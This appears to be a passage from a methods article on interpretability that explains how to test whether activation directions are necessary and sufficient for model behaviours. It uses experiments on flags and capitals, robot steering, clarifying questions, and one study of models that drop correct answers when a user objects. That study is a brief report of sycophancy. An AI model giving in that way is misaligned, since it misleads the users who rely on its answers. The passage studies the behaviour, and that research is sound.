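Suppose a researcher tests 100 matched pairs of prompts, and removal and installation each succeed on 60. They might succeed on the same 60 pairs, or have only 20 in common. In general, if the two success rates are N and S, the share of pairs on which both succeed is at most the smaller rate and at least N + S − 1, or zero if that is negative. If both rates are 90%, both tests succeed on at least 80% of the pairs, but if both rates are 50%, there may be no pair on which both succeed.

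*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* measures this joint rate directly. In its main experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, saw a national flag and had to name the country's capital. The researchers also asked each question with a plain grey image, and kept only the examples that the model answered correctly with the flag and incorrectly without it. They then intervened on a set of directions related to the country, using three measures:

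- **Necessity:** In the run with the flag, they replaced the components along these directions with their values from the grey-image run. An example passed if the answer became wrong.
- **Sufficiency:** In the run with the grey image, they replaced the same components with their values from the flag run. An example passed if the answer became correct.
- **Joint rate:** This is the share of examples that passed both tests.

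With the largest set of directions, about 85% of examples passed the sufficiency test, but only 15% passed both tests. So on about 70% of examples, the components could restore the answer, but the original answer did not need them. Those examples behave like OR gates. Between 15% and 30% of examples must have passed the necessity test, because the 15% that passed both tests did, and the 15% that failed the sufficiency test might have.

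The researchers suggest that other components also supported the original answers. For example, the selected directions may have held enough information about the country to restore the answer, while the information that remained after the replacement was also enough to produce it. The figures are rough because the experiment used at most 50 flags, and 15% of them is only about seven.

The pattern changed when the researchers used directions for the capital itself. With the broader sets, the joint rate was close to the necessity rate, so in most cases where the components were necessary for the answer, restoring them was also enough to recover it. Directions closer to the answer may leave fewer alternative routes to it, but they also provide less information about how the model got from the flag to the capital.

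In all nine models tested, the joint rate for country directions was below the sufficiency rate. A joint rate can never exceed either of the rates it combines, so the size of the gap matters more than its presence. The gap was especially large in the bigger Gemma and DeepSeek models. The necessity rate also fell as model size increased in all three model families. This could mean that larger models have more redundancy, or that a fixed number of directions covers a smaller share of what a larger model represents about a country.

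Most experiments on chat behaviour cannot produce a joint rate, because they ablate a direction on one set of prompts and add it on another. Matched pairs of prompts would make a joint rate possible. For refusal, each pair could be a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording. The result would still differ from Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency, which compares a direction's presence and absence on the same prompt, because each test would use a different prompt from the pair.

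### An informative failure of both tests

*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) gives an example of the fourth row, using three models that steer a robot to follow a person. In simulation, the researchers turned the robot abruptly so that the person left its view. A linear probe on the activations where the model computes its next move could read which way the robot had turned. But steering along the probe's direction never made the robot turn back more often, and erasing the direction changed the share of correct turns by at most one percentage point.

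The erasure result would be weak evidence on its own. After a sudden loss of the person, the robots turned back only slightly more often than chance, which left little correct behaviour to remove. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore also rendered each rotation in mirror image and copied activations from the mirrored run into the original. They measured how much of the mirror's effect on the next turn each copy carried:

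M = Σ sign(D) Δ / Σ |D|

For each event, D is the change in the turn caused by mirroring, and Δ is the change caused by copying the activations. If mirroring changes two turns by 10° and −6°, and copying changes them by 0.2° and −0.1°, then M = (0.2 + 0.1)/(10 + 6) ≈ 2%.

Copying the component along the decoded direction transferred less than 3% of the effect at every layer. Copying the whole decision state, the positive control, transferred 73–100%, so the method could detect an effect at that place in the model.

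Mirroring also moved the person in the image, and the robots mostly turned according to where the person appeared. So the positive control shows that the copying worked, but not that the models used the rotation. When the person was out of view, the decoded direction still carried at most 5% at the final state. Zlotnikov and colleagues note that the models might use the rotation in a nonlinear or distributed form that their tests would miss.

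### An order for the checks

A researcher can save work by running the checks that other results depend on first:

1. **Fix the design.** Choose the behaviour, the scoring, the layers and the doses, and set aside prompts for testing.
2. **Check the direction.** Fit it again on different prompts to see whether it is stable, and test whether it predicts the behaviour on new ones.
3. **Run a positive control.** Use the same method on an effect that should exist.
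4. **Add the direction.** Use several doses, including the ordinary difference between prompts with and without the behaviour, and compare it with other directions.
5. **Ablate the direction.** Include a matched random direction, an average replacement value and unrelated tasks.
6. **Follow up the failures.** Use the experiments in the table of outcomes.
7. **Score both tests on the same pairs.** Swap ordinary values between matched prompts.

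Aamir and Bin Adil followed much of the first half of this list in their study of models that give in to a user's objection. They published their hypotheses, pass marks and running order before collecting data. Their experience shows that the design also has to cover how the models are run. Running them at lower numerical precision changed about one label in ten. Two programs running the same model gave different replies often enough to distort a small effect, so Aamir and Bin Adil used the same program to generate the ablated and unablated replies.

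Ablation can change which examples qualify for a test. Aamir and Bin Adil wanted to know how often a model abandons a correct answer, but ablating the direction also changed some of the first answers. They compared only the questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without ablation. Otherwise, a change in the mix of questions could be mistaken for a change in how readily the model abandons correct answers.

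Researchers should use the second check to prioritise directions, not to exclude them. A behaviour can depend on a direction that is equally active on every prompt, and such a direction cannot predict when the behaviour occurs.

### The procedure applied to clarifying questions

Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions in Llama-3.3-70B includes enough of these checks to show how a claim is built from them. A panel of models labelled the replies, and Llama always generated its most likely next token, so its output was repeatable.

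The direction did well on the second check. It was stable across the two halves of the prompts (cosine similarity 0.82), and a probe at the best layer predicted the behaviour on new prompts with 87% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%).

Jalal-Kamali trained another probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written the replies, and the probe reached 72%. Some of the difference between the two groups therefore lies in the prompts, probably in how ambiguous they are, and the direction might partly represent that.

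In the addition test, Jalal-Kamali added αr at layer 40 and measured how often the model asked a question on the 50 test prompts.

| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The rate rose at every step, and the replies stayed fluent at both extremes. The effect reverses with the sign of α, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain it. The reported significance test implies that at α = 12, 23 of the 30 replies that had lacked a question gained one, and no reply lost one. The estimated probability of sufficiency is therefore 23/30 ≈ 77%, but only when the added vector is about as large as the whole residual stream. At α = 3, the rate rose by just 10 percentage points.

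Ablating the direction cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 of 50 in the first half of the prompts and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the second, while ablating a random direction left 19 and 23. In the first half, 14 questions disappeared and 2 new ones appeared, while in the second half 18 disappeared and none appeared. Ablation therefore stopped 32 of the 44 original questions, which puts the probability of necessity at about 73%, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 84%. In the first half, ablation at every layer left clarifying questions on 18% of prompts, close to the 16% left by subtracting 3 at layer 40.

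The direction passes both tests, at least in part, so the result belongs in the first row of the table. It supports the claim that, on mildly conflicting requests like these, most of Llama-3.3-70B's clarifying questions depend on a direction found at layer 40, and adding enough of that direction makes the model ask more of them. It does not support the claim that the direction represents a decision to ask, or that it is sufficient at its usual strength.

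Several checks are missing, and they affect different parts of the claim:

- **Ordinary dose:** The paper compares α with the length of the residual stream, but not with the distance between the two groups of prompts along the direction. Without that distance, we cannot tell which of the doses, if any, is ordinary.
- **Control directions for addition:** The random control covers only ablation. The addition test also needs random vectors and a direction for a related trait, such as hesitancy.
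- **Ablation controls:** A random direction matched for its average squared component would be a fairer comparison. Setting the component to its average on prompts that the model answered directly would show whether the loss of an offset contributed to the result.
- **Unrelated tasks:** The paper reports no test of whether ablation harms the model's other abilities.
- **Surviving questions:** Twelve of the original 44 questions survived ablation. A refit check and a joint ablation could show whether another direction sustains them.
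- **Ambiguity:** Prompts matched for ambiguity would help separate a direction for asking questions from one for noticing that a request is unclear.
- **Joint rate:** The addition result concerns prompts that the model had answered, and the ablation result concerns prompts on which it had asked a question. Matched pairs would show how often both tests succeed together.

The ablation controls and tests on unrelated tasks should come first, because they could overturn the finding that the behaviour depends on the direction. Steering at an ordinary strength should come next, because the evidence for sufficiency comes mainly from the strongest steering. The remaining checks would mostly clarify what the direction represents and how much of the behaviour it explains.
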